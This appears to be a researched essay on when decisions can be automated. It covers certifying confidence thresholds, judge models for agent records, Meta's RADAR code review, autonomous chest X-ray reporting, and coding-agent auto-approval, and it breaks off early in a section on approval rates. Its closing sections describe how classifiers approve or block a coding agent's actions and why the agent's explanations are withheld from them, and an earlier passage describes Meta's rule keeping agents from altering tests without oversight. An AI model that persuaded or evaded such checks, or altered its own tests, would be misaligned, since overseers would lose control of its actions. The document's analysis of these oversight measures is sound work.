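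Raising the threshold does not necessarily lower the error rate. Lonkar notes that a higher threshold can only shrink coverage, while its effect on the error rate depends on whether the scores rank decisions well. Suppose 6,000 of the desk's 7,000 automated claims score 0.95 and include 100 errors, while the other 1,000 score 0.99 and include 40, because forged photographs look especially convincing. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would double the automated error rate, from 2 to 4 per cent.

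### When staff time runs short

The cost rule assumes that the retailer can buy another review for $4 whenever it needs one. Lonkar drops this assumption and chooses the threshold for the whole workflow, to minimise the sum of the losses from automated decisions, the losses that remain after human review, and the cost of the reviews, which is weighted by how much the organisation cares about staff effort. The threshold must also keep the error rate for each critical kind of mistake within its own limit, even allowing for sampling error, and keep the reviews within the available staff hours.

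Suppose 600 of the refund desk's weekly claims score between 0.90 and 0.93, and the system decides 91.5 per cent of them correctly. If these claims stay in the automated tier, the system's 51 mistakes cost $4,080 and the audits cost $120. If staff review them instead, the reviews cost $2,400 and the reviewers' 12 mistakes cost $960. Raising the threshold to 0.93 saves $840 a week and lowers the automated error rate from 2 to 1.4 per cent, but it adds 40 hours of staff time to the present 200. If the retailer cannot find those hours, it has to keep the lower threshold and accept the extra mistakes, provided they are within its error limit.

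The conditions can also conflict. If the error limit required a threshold of at least 0.95 and the staff could only cope with the queue at 0.90 or below, no threshold would meet both conditions. Lonkar concludes that such a system doesn't qualify for automatic processing, and that the organisation should not relax the error limit after seeing the test results. The remaining options are more reviewers, a better score or a narrower set of claims. The proposal is theoretical, and Lonkar has not tried it on a real workflow.

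### Separate thresholds for paying and refusing

A wrong refusal and a wrong payment cost different amounts. After a wrong refusal, the retailer may lose the customer and have to deal with a disputed card payment.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses Chow's rule for two options as a pair of cut-offs on a single probability. For the refund desk, this is the probability that a claim is valid. The system pays claims above the upper cut-off, refuses those below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. If wrongly paying a claim costs the same as wrongly refusing one, the cut-offs are equally far from 0.5. For example, they are 0.8 and 0.2 if sending a claim to a person costs a fifth as much as a mistake.

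Suppose a wrong refusal costs the retailer $300 and a wrong payment still costs $80. The earlier formula gives a threshold of about 0.967 for refusals and 0.933 for payments. The system therefore pays claims that are at least 93.3 per cent likely to be valid and refuses those that are at most 3.3 per cent likely to be valid.

Separate thresholds would make sense even if the costs were equal, because the scores may be less reliable for one kind of decision. Suppose the 7,000 automated decisions consist of 6,000 payments, of which 60 are wrong, and 1,000 refusals, of which 80 are wrong. The overall error rate is 2 per cent, but 8 per cent of the refused customers were entitled to their money. A single error limit of 3 per cent would not reveal the higher error rate among refusals. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that when the estimated probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives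 the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and a threshold for each class does better. It illustrates this with the classification of satellite and other remote-sensing images.

### Certifying a threshold

A retailer that starts from an error limit can test thresholds against it by taking past requests for which careful reviewers have established the right answer, and counting the errors above each threshold. But the lowest threshold that passes may have done so by luck. Several recent papers guard against this with similar procedures, and call the result a certificate.

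Before looking at the labelled cases, the organisation writes down a short list of candidate thresholds and the probability of a false certificate it will tolerate, often 5 per cent. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which certifies the automatic grading of mathematical arguments, assumes this order in its proof, and also assumes that nobody used the labelled cases to build the scores.

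For each candidate, the organisation then counts the automated cases, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes this as the largest error rate consistent with the errors observed. More exactly, it is the error rate at which a sample of *n* cases would contain *k* or fewer errors with only a small probability γ. To find it, one solves

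Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *u*^*i* (1 − *u*)^(*n* − *i*) = γ

for *u*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*.

The value of γ has to allow for the number of candidate thresholds. If the retailer tests five and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing when it shouldn't, the chance that at least one wrongly passes could be as high as 25 per cent. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by five, so that γ is 0.01, and this keeps the total within 5 per cent. The organisation then keeps the candidate with the most coverage among those whose upper bound is within the limit.

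Suppose the refund desk sets an error limit of 3 per cent and establishes the right answer for 1,250 requests, an eighth of a week's total. The desk's rules send 150 of them to staff, and the system scores the other 1,100.

| Threshold | Coverage | Automated claims | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 76% | 950 | 29 | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 875 | 18 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
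| 0.93 | 64% | 800 | 11 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.95 | 56% | 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.97 | 42% | 520 | 4 | 0.8% | 2.2% |

The desk can certify a threshold of 0.93, but not the present one of 0.90. Although the observed error rate at 0.90 is well under the limit, a true rate of 3.5 per cent could still have produced so few errors.

If no candidate threshold passes, every case goes to review. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) applies the procedure to a compressed medical model that sends uncertain cases to the full-precision version. When no candidate passes, the paper sets the threshold to infinity. It adds that this does not certify the compressed model as risk-free, because the model then decides no cases.

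Small samples often lead to that outcome. In the most favourable case, a sample of *n* cases with no errors, Lonkar's upper bound on the error rate is 1 − γ^(1/*n*). With 95 per cent confidence and a single candidate threshold, a limit of one error in a thousand takes about 2,995 error-free cases. Looser limits need far fewer cases. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which certifies when a reasoning model should answer, tests ten thresholds and allows a 10 per cent chance of a false certificate. It needs at least 44 automated cases for an error limit of 10 per cent, 21 for 20 per cent and 13 for 30 per cent.

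Testing the minimum number of cases does not guarantee that a threshold will pass. With 44 cases and a 10 per cent limit, a single error is enough to fail. A threshold with a true error rate of 5 per cent would fail about nine times in ten, and one with a true rate of 1 per cent would fail about a third of the time. *Available Guardrails* uses this relationship for planning and finds that the chance of obtaining a certificate falls sharply as the true error rate approaches the limit.

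Two less wasteful methods also allow for several candidates. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) uses fixed-sequence testing, which sets the order of the tests in advance and stops at the first failure, so each test can use the full 5 per cent. At the refund desk, the tests would start at 0.97 and work down. The threshold of 0.93 would pass with an upper bound of 2.3 per cent instead of 2.7, and 0.90 would fail narrowly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) chooses one threshold on one batch of labelled cases and certifies it on a second. It limits two kinds of error, answering unanswerable questions and giving wrong answers, and splits the permitted chance of a false certificate between them. A desk with separate thresholds for payments and refusals could split that chance between the two thresholds.

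A certificate covers only the set-up that the organisation tested. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* points out that certificates for several models or error limits carry no joint guarantee, so if a retailer tests ten models and picks the one that passes, that model may have passed by chance. The evidence also becomes less reliable as the claims change.

### Cases that come in groups

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that cases are independent. If 40 customers claim for kettles from the same faulty batch, the system will probably decide all 40 claims correctly or all 40 wrongly, so together they provide little more evidence of its reliability than a single claim would.

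Gan and colleagues studied this problem using judge models that score the records of AI agents' work. Records with low scores count as failures, those with high scores count as successes, and people review only the rest. Developers usually run many attempts at the same tasks, and attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together because some tasks are harder than others. The correlation between outcomes on the same task was between 0.25 and 0.81 in six of the study's seven collections of records.

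A standard correction for this loss of information divides the number of records by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* is the correlation. The result is the number of independent records that would be equally informative. One collection held 512 attempts at 32 simple web tasks, 16 for each task, with a correlation of 0.80. The divisor is 13, so the 512 records are about as informative as 39 independent ones.

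On this collection, the usual certificate, with an error limit of 20 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, allowed a threshold for automatic rejection that covered 98 per cent of the attempts. But only 16 per cent of the attempts had succeeded, so a judge that called every attempt a failure would also have stayed within the limit, with an error rate of 16 per cent. Gan and colleagues then drew 32 tasks at random from the 32, allowing repeats, and recalculated the error rate. They repeated this 3,000 times. The error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5 per cent of the draws, against the 5 per cent allowed by the certificate. With an error limit of 10 per cent, it exceeded the limit in 6.9 per cent of the draws. In the other collections, the figure was never above 3.2 per cent.

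The 17.5 and 5 per cent figures are not quite comparable. The certificate guarantees a limit on the long-run error rate over all tasks of this kind, while the redrawing shows how much the rate varies from one batch of 32 tasks to the next. In simulations where Gan and colleagues knew the long-run rate, the usual certificate's guarantee held, even in three set-ups designed to break it. The correction for trying 40 thresholds had left a wide safety margin. The evidence against the usual certificate therefore comes from one real collection. That evidence still matters to an organisation that has to meet its error limit every month, because variation between batches can push it over the limit.

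Their alternative is the task-level bootstrap. For each of 40 candidate thresholds, the software repeatedly draws a random set of whole tasks, with all their attempts, and calculates the error rate. It approves a threshold if the error rate is within the limit in all but 0.125 per cent of the draws (5 per cent divided by 40). It then keeps the approved threshold with the most coverage.

The bootstrap approaches the right answer as the number of tasks grows, but no theorem bounds its error for a finite number of tasks, such as 32 or 84. Gan and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 20 to 500 tasks, and the true error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1 per cent of the trials. On real records, they set thresholds on some tasks, with a limit of 10 per cent, and found error rates of 0.8 to 3.7 per cent on others.

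Methods with a proof did not certify a threshold on any of the seven collections. One of them keeps a single attempt per task, which makes the cases independent but leaves very few. With 40 candidate thresholds and an error limit of 10 per cent, certifying one requires at least 64 automated cases without an error. The largest collection of customer-service dialogues had 1,280 records in its test set but only 84 tasks, so the judge would have had to automate three-quarters of the tasks without an error.

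### How much a judge can take over

The small judge that Gan and colleagues trained could decide 30 per cent of the customer-service dialogues and 59 per cent of the records from live websites, with the threshold set by the bootstrap for an error limit of 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If reading a record takes six minutes, this would save about 30 hours per thousand dialogues and 59 hours per thousand web records. Before training, the judge could decide none of the dialogues and 51 per cent of the web records. Most of the gain came from training on labelled verdicts. A further stage, which penalised the judge more for rejecting a success than for accepting a failure, added less than 3 percentage points in each case.

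These shares consist entirely of automatic rejections. At a limit of 10 per cent, no judge could certify the automatic approval of successes on any collection. At 20 per cent, only the trained judge could, and only for 27 per cent of the customer-service dialogues. People would still have to read nearly every record before counting it as a success. This is discouraging for businesses, because approval is often the decision they most want to automate.

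Much larger models did not do reliably better.

| Judge | How it gave its score | Share certified, live websites | Share certified, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained judge | Token probability | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning, then a stated probability | 0.70 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reasoning, then a stated probability | 0.50 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement among ten answers | 0 | not tested |
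| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning, then a stated probability | 0 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agreement among five answers | 0 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | Token probability | 0 | not tested |

The comparison somewhat favours the small judge, which had trained on other records from the same collections. Claude Sonnet 5's result on the customer-service dialogues also covers only 741 of its 1,280 answers, because the software could not extract a probability from the rest. The scoring method mattered as much as the model. On the web records, Claude Sonnet 5 certified half when it stated a probability and none when its score came from repeated answers.

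If no threshold can be certified for a judge, recalibrating its scores won't help, because recalibration doesn't change how the records are ranked. Each candidate threshold is a position in that ranking, such as the cutoff for the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of records, so it still covers the same records, with the same errors. For the same reason, certifying a threshold doesn't require calibrated scores, although Chow's rule does. A retailer with a good ranking but unreliable probabilities should therefore set an error limit and certify a threshold, and use the cost formula only after recalibrating the scores.

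Gan and colleagues also found that they could predict the certified share fairly well before training a judge. If *π* is the share of attempts that succeeded and *A* is the untrained judge's AUROC, the share that the best judge could certify for automatic rejection was close to

1.08 × (1 − *π*) × (2*A* − 1) − 0.05.

With *π* at 0.26 and *A* at 0.897 for the web records, the formula gives 0.585, the same share that the trained judge reached before rounding. The formula is based on only seven collections and one training run for each judge, so its constants may not carry over to refund claims. But it is an easy first check on whether a set of decisions is worth trying to automate, because estimating both inputs takes only a few hundred labelled cases.

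## Which decisions count as routine

A certified threshold limits how often the system is wrong, but the remaining errors can still cause harm that is severe, stays hidden for a long time or cannot be undone. An organisation therefore has to settle separately which types of decision are routine, and apply the threshold only to those.

A type of decision is a good candidate for automation if it comes up often, a single mistake does little harm, staff can reverse mistakes, and mistakes become apparent without a search and rarely share a cause. Few types meet every condition, but strength on one can partly make up for weakness on another. For example, the refund desk struggles to get money back once it has paid, but it limits the damage by automating only claims of up to $100.

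### The conditions in detail

Automating a frequent type of decision saves more staff time, and its error rate can be checked sooner. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 3 per cent takes at least 99 cases without a mistake. The refund desk receives that many claims in under two hours, but a type of decision that comes up ten times a year would take about ten years to produce them.

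The retailer needs to limit the largest possible loss as well as the average loss. The cost rule would let the system settle a $50,000 claim alone at a score of 0.99, because the rule never requires a score above 0.98 when reviewers are wrong 2 per cent of the time. This is sound only if decisions with that score on claims of that size are right 99 per cent of the time, and few retailers see enough such claims to check. A cap on the claim amount limits the loss even when the score is misleading.

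How reversible a decision is depends on how much money and time it takes to undo. A claims desk can pay a wrongly refused claim a week late, with an apology, but it cannot take back an email that disclosed one customer's address to another. A delay between decision and action can help because it gives staff time to cancel.

Staff can reverse only the mistakes they notice. A silent error, such as an overpaid refund, produces no complaint, alarm or visible failure until long after the decision, if ever. When most errors are silent, the organisation depends on audits to learn its error rate.

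The same average error rate can come from scattered mistakes or from one large failure, so it matters whether errors share a cause. If the desk's 140 weekly errors are unrelated, the total will vary a little from week to week and cost around $11,200 at $80 each. If instead the only errors come from a faulty update that makes all 7,000 decisions wrong in one week each year, the yearly average is still about 2 per cent, but the retailer could lose $560,000 in that week. A daily limit on the total refunds the system may pay would reduce the damage from a fault that made it approve everything.

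A confident decision can fail all these conditions. Suppose the refund system also proposes to close the accounts of customers who seem to be abusing refunds, and gives one closure a score of 0.99. That closure should wait for a person, even though the kettle claim scored only 0.94. The retailer closes about six accounts a month, so a full year without a mistake would be consistent with an error rate of 4 per cent. A customer's future business may be worth far more than $100. Reopening the account will not bring back a customer who has moved to a competitor, and one who can no longer log in may never complain. If the system treats a shared address as a sign of abuse, it could wrongly close the account of everyone in a student residence, each time with a score of 0.99.

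### RADAR, Meta's automatic code review

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has turned conditions like these into rules for approving changes to its software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), from inside the company. Normally, a colleague reads an engineer's proposed change before it lands (joins the shared code). In one year, the amount of code in each change landed by a person more than doubled and the number of changes per developer rose by 51 per cent, mostly because of AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. RADAR takes over some of this reviewing and lands many of the changes it approves.

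Software at Meta is well suited to this approach. The company makes many changes, runs automated tests before they land, and releases new code to users in stages. Its engineers monitor the results and can quickly roll back a bad change. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a company with weaker testing or less gradual releases might not get the same results.

The rules depend on who or what wrote the change.

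| Source of the change | What Meta vets in advance | Risk-score cut-off | AI reviewer reads each change | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation without AI | The transformation itself | None | No | No |
| Bulk change written by AI | The tool's configuration | 20th percentile | Yes | No |
| AI agent following a runbook | The runbook's record over 60 days | 50th percentile for approved runbooks, 20th for others | Yes | Yes |
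| Employee | Job, experience and on-call duty | 5th percentile | Yes | No |

Each organisation within Meta can set its own cut-offs. One effectively bypasses the risk score for changes made by bots and relies on the AI reviewer.

A fixed transformation might reorganise the import lines at the top of thousands of files in the same way. People approve the transformation once and then don't need to review each change it produces. This is a sensible way to handle errors that share a cause, because a flaw in the transformation would show up in every file.

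A runbook is a set of prepared instructions for an AI agent, for example on how to remove unused code. To qualify for automatic landing, it must have gone 60 days without causing a production incident (a failure in live software), with few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers. It must also have landed a minimum number of changes, which Adams and colleagues do not state. The minimum matters because a runbook with 300 incident-free changes could still have a true incident rate as high as 1 per cent, which would mean 20 incidents a day at 2,000 daily changes. Meta caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, mainly to stop any one of them from flooding the queue, but the caps also limit how many incidents a runbook could cause.

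Some changes never qualify, whatever their scores. A blocklist excludes some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. Another rule excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents do not alter the testing system without oversight. RADAR also leaves decisions about open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, to people. For employees' changes, it also uses lists of forbidden phrases and files.

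The risk score is a model's prediction of how likely a change is to cause harm, chiefly a production incident, so it is not a confidence score. A cut-off at the 5th percentile admits the 5 per cent of changes with the lowest predicted risk, and a cut-off at the 50th admits the lower-risk half. A percentile cut-off fixes the share of changes that pass, not how risky they are. If Meta recalculates the percentiles as its code evolves, a cut-off at the 50th will still admit half of all changes even if AI agents make every change riskier.

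The AI reviewer, a language model, then reads the code and categorizes each part of the change. Safe categories include formatting, extra logging and the removal of dead code. Warning signs include logic errors, security holes and large structural changes. A change can skip human review only if every part falls into a safe category and the reviewer reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any warning sign sends the change to a person, regardless of the reviewer's confidence. Adams and colleagues publish no calibration figures for this score, so nobody outside Meta can tell how often the reviewer is right when it reports an 8.

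The steps after approval also depend on the source of the change. Changes from bots land after a set delay, during which a person can reject them, as at the sixth step of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a human has limited time for a veto. If nobody rejects them, they land without any human review. An employee whose change passes the checks can land it immediately with a deferred review, in which a colleague reads the code afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria and waives the deferred review if the change meets those too. Only changes that still have a deferred review routinely get a retrospective audit. Adams and colleagues describe monitoring of the whole process but no random audit of the changes that people never read.

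### How far to trust the RADAR results

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62 per cent, with a peak of about 25,000 reviews a day. The changes it reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Meta relaxed a risk-score cut-off from the 25th to the 50th percentile, after which RADAR approved 60.31 per cent of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without making the code less safe.

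The figures show that such a system can run at a very large scale. They are much weaker evidence that it reviews code as safely as people do, because RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 per cent of changes cause the remaining 40 per cent of incidents, so their incident rate is less than a thirteenth of the rate among flagged changes, even before RADAR reviews anything. A stricter cut-off, together with a preference for formatting and dead code, could account for much of the remaining difference in incident rates.

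Adams and colleagues report that the differences in both rates are highly statistically significant. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain them, but selection could, because Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. A fairer test would take changes that pass all the checks, send a random half to human reviewers and compare the outcomes.

Adams and colleagues also calculate both rates out of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 it did not land, which makes the automated tier look better than it is. If every revert and incident came from the landed changes, the rates for those changes would be 1.6 times as high. They would still be low, at about half the revert rate and one thirty-first of the incident rate for other changes.

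The evidence on the relaxed cut-off is weaker. Adams and colleagues ran no statistical test on it and do not give the earlier approval rate, so readers cannot tell how much the rate rose. They cite revert and incident rates as evidence of continued safety, but these are the same overall rates for all 535,290 changes, made both before and after the relaxation, so a later rise in errors might not show. They also acknowledge that Meta may have altered the models, rules and sources at around the same time.

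Counts of reverts and incidents miss errors that nobody noticed. They can also miss faults that engineers repaired without reverting the change or declaring an incident, and they sometimes include harmless changes reverted as a precaution. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never appear in either count. A random audit of the landed changes could find such faults. The deferred reviews could also reveal some of them, but Adams and colleagues do not report the results of those reviews. According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents and judged none to have been "detected by a human reviewer", which probably means that ordinary review would have missed them too. That is reassuring about the incidents, but it doesn't show whether review would have caught faults that never led to one.

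Adams and colleagues report that the median time from publishing a change to closing it was more than 330 per cent lower with RADAR than with human review. This is impossible, because a reduction of 100 per cent would bring the time to zero. If they mean that human-reviewed changes took 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70 per cent, and if they mean 4.3 times, it is about 77 per cent. The time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35 per cent. Both comparisons favour RADAR because it handles simple changes, which would probably close faster under any reviewer.

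### Meta's internal risk assessments

Before Meta launches a product or feature, it assesses the risks to users, such as harm to children or misuse of personal data. Human evaluators used to do nearly all of these assessments. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), which drew on internal documents, the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of them. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. Humans would still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

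Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. The documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, though few outsiders would call all of these low-risk.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed this account in an interview reported by IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," Sherman said. According to Sherman, people write rules in advance for decisions that need no nuanced discussion, such as when to delete data, and software applies them. Sherman said a person handles anything the software flags or the rules do not cover. But Sherman confirmed that the new process includes the questionnaire and the instant decision, and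 named youth protection and AI governance among the first areas to use it.

The two accounts differ more on which choices count as decisions than on the software. Even if people wrote every rule, somebody still has to determine whether a rule fits a particular product, using the team's answers to the questionnaire. If a team doesn't realise that its new feature reveals where users live, it will answer in good faith, and the software will apply the wrong rules even though it is working properly. The kettle refund went wrong in a similar way.

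The product team also has an interest in the outcome, because Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, according to NPR. NPR also reports that these teams decide whether to ask for a manual review in the risk assessments. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta's code review has a better safeguard, because under RADAR an engineer can ask for more review than the rules demand but cannot declare a change low-risk to avoid it.

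Meta went further in October 2025 and cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, attributed the cuts to technology that could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that more than 100 jobs were cut, and notes that Meta's 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires independent privacy audits every other year until 2039. These audits give outsiders some check on the privacy programme, but they are too infrequent to catch a bad launch before it affects people.

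Protti (2026) writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI was doing a first pass in most cases by March 2026. Experts check its work for accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact questions, and Protti describes manual processes as the fallback. This sounds closer to human review of the AI's work than to the instant decisions in NPR's report, but Protti does not say how many projects a person examines before launch. Protti also writes that the programme delivers much better outcomes, but does not give an error rate.

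Meta's *Privacy progress update* says the company reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. At NPR's figure of 90 per cent, about 1,620 of these would get an automated decision and 180 would go to people. According to the update, Meta has hundreds of reusable requirements and sends new products that these may not cover, including some AI products, to senior experts, whose decisions become requirements for later products. Each hard case the experts settle therefore adds to the set of routine cases, which is efficient as long as the later products resemble the one the experts reviewed.

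Writing for the privacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI is unsuited to assessing these risks and that regulators should hold Meta to account. Meta's process as a whole comfortably meets only one of the conditions, frequency. One bad approval can harm millions of users. Meta can withdraw a feature but not the personal data it has exposed, harm to users may take years to surface, and a badly written requirement affects every product that relies on it. Part of the work does look routine, though, and software may well apply a deadline for deleting data more consistently than busy staff would.

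Meta could therefore learn more from auditing how projects are sorted than from auditing the decisions alone. Independent reviewers could assess a random sample of the projects that skipped manual review, without relying on the teams' answers, to estimate how many such projects were not low-risk.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Reading chest X-rays meets the frequency condition better than almost any other medical decision. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) estimate that chest X-rays make up about 40 per cent of diagnostic imaging, and put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30 per cent. Most of the images show nothing wrong. Studies cited in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of research on automatic sorting, found abnormalities in 1 to 20 per cent of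 images. Under the proposal, software would report the normal images by itself and send the others to radiologists.

When the software wrongly reports an image as normal, the error goes unnoticed at the time because the patient goes home reassured and the doctor stops looking. If a small tumour was visible, it may be found only months later, when treatment is harder, and even then nobody may go back to the old image. But if the software wrongly calls an image abnormal, a radiologist looks at it and can correct the mistake.

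Developers therefore set the software to miss as few abnormal images as possible. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the software detects, and specificity is the share of normal images that it recognises as normal. Nash and colleagues cite studies with a sensitivity above 99 per cent, but at those settings specificity was only 28 to 67 per cent. The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 images, assuming a sensitivity of exactly 99 per cent.

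| Abnormal images | Abnormal images missed | Images reported automatically | Automated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 277 to 663 | 0.02% to 0.04% |
| 100 | 1 | 253 to 604 | 0.17% to 0.40% |
| 200 | 2 | 226 to 538 | 0.37% to 0.88% |

The software is the same in every row, but the automated error rate depends heavily on how many patients are ill, so a hospital cannot use the figure from a screening programme for healthy people. Useless software can also have a low error rate. If ten images in 1,000 are abnormal, a program that called every image normal would have an automated error rate of 1 per cent and would miss every sick patient. For silent and serious errors, the organisation therefore needs to limit both the error rate and the share of abnormal cases that the system misses.

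Radiologists make silent errors too. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a study at two hospitals in which software checked 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported. The software found a discrepancy between image and report in 5,289 cases. A radiologist working for the software company judged that 47 of these contained a relevant missed finding, and the hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35. Twenty-five of the 35 were lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. The confirmed misses came to about 1.4 per 1,000 images, which is a minimum because nobody rechecked the images where the software and the report agreed.

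That is similar to the one or two misses per 1,000 in the lower rows of the table, but the two figures are not comparable because the hospital study counted only clinically important findings, while the sensitivity studies used their own definitions of an abnormal image. Still, the comparison shows why autonomous software should not have to be perfect. Nash and colleagues propose that it should at least meet the professional standards for people who report chest X-rays.

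Testing that requires an agreed definition of "normal", and Nash and colleagues found no consensus. In one study, an image counted as normal only if it showed no chronic changes or anatomical variations, and minor findings had a separate category, "unremarkable". An image that is normal for an elderly patient with lung disease might be alarming in a young patient, and after an operation, what counts as normal depends on whether the changes are the expected ones. A broad definition lets the software report more images, but more findings may go unmentioned. As with Meta's low-risk projects, much of the risk depends on how people define the category.

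A correct reading of an X-ray can still lead to the wrong decision for the patient. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even though the X-ray is normal. The software's high confidence score can be justified by the image but take no account of why the doctor requested it. A hospital could handle some of these cases with a rule, such as sending every X-ray with suspected cancer on the request form to a radiologist, whatever the score.

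Regulators differ on whether AI may report scans without human sign-off. UK rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report, so autonomous reporting is currently illegal there, according to Nash and colleagues. In the European Union, Oxipit has a CE mark, the certificate a medical device needs for sale there, for software that reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. For breast screening, Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that Vara received a CE certificate in September 2026 for automatic reports on normal examinations in 32 European countries. The United States is at an earlier stage with chest X-rays. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reports that software under development there would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. Its "breakthrough"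 status speeds up the regulator's review but does not authorise sales.

Patients may be harder to convince than regulators. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of respondents supported using AI in radiology but only 5 per cent endorsed autonomous AI. They argue that hospitals should label automatic reports and let patients opt out, which UK data protection law may already require.

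Automation also removes one of the usual ways of finding mistakes. Radiology departments' discrepancy audits compare human readings, so they cannot cover images that no person has read. Reports of harm are a poor replacement, because hospitals report few problems with medical devices and a missed abnormality may never be recognized as a device problem. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists a random sample of the images that the software classified as normal. At the error rates in the middle row of the table, radiologists would have to read about 250 to 600 images to find one miss.

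The rereading would also let radiologists keep seeing normal images. Those who see only abnormal or difficult images may become less sure of what normal looks like, and trainees need many normal images to learn from. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that trainees could give a second opinion on images the software has already reported as normal. Adams and colleagues raise a similar concern about automating code review, because engineers learn about each other's work through it. They expect the loss of this learning to matter more as automation spreads.

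## Approval beforehand compared with review afterwards

RADAR and the chest X-ray software both take over from a person who used to look at each case before anything happened. The argument for removing that person has five premises:

1. People who approve routine decisions rarely have anything to catch.
2. Their attention therefore fades.
3. An automated check catches at least as many bad decisions as they do.
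4. Staff can later find and undo the bad decisions that the check misses.
5. The time that approvers save goes to hard cases and audits.

An organisation can be right about some of these and wrong about others. For example, its approvers may well approve decisions without reading them, but the organisation may still not find the errors afterwards.

Coding agents provide the best evidence on the first three premises, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both replaced human approval with software for many programmers and published some of the results.

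### Auto mode and Auto-review

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In the older arrangement, it shows the programmer a permission prompt before running any command that might do harm. In Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a second AI model can now approve or reject these commands instead.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code's version, called auto mode, sorts the agent's actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder also skip the check, because programmers can review them later with version control. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so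 the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex agent gets approval for certain actions before taking them. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit only certain files and has no network access. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent called Auto-review weighs the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage, then approves or denies the request.

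Both checks run before the action, as the refund desk's threshold does. People can then review the actions that the checks allowed.

### How often there is anything to catch

At the refund desk, the first premise follows from the threshold. If 2 per cent of automated decisions are wrong, a person who had to approve them all would see one wrong decision in 50, or one every three hours and 20 minutes at four minutes a claim.

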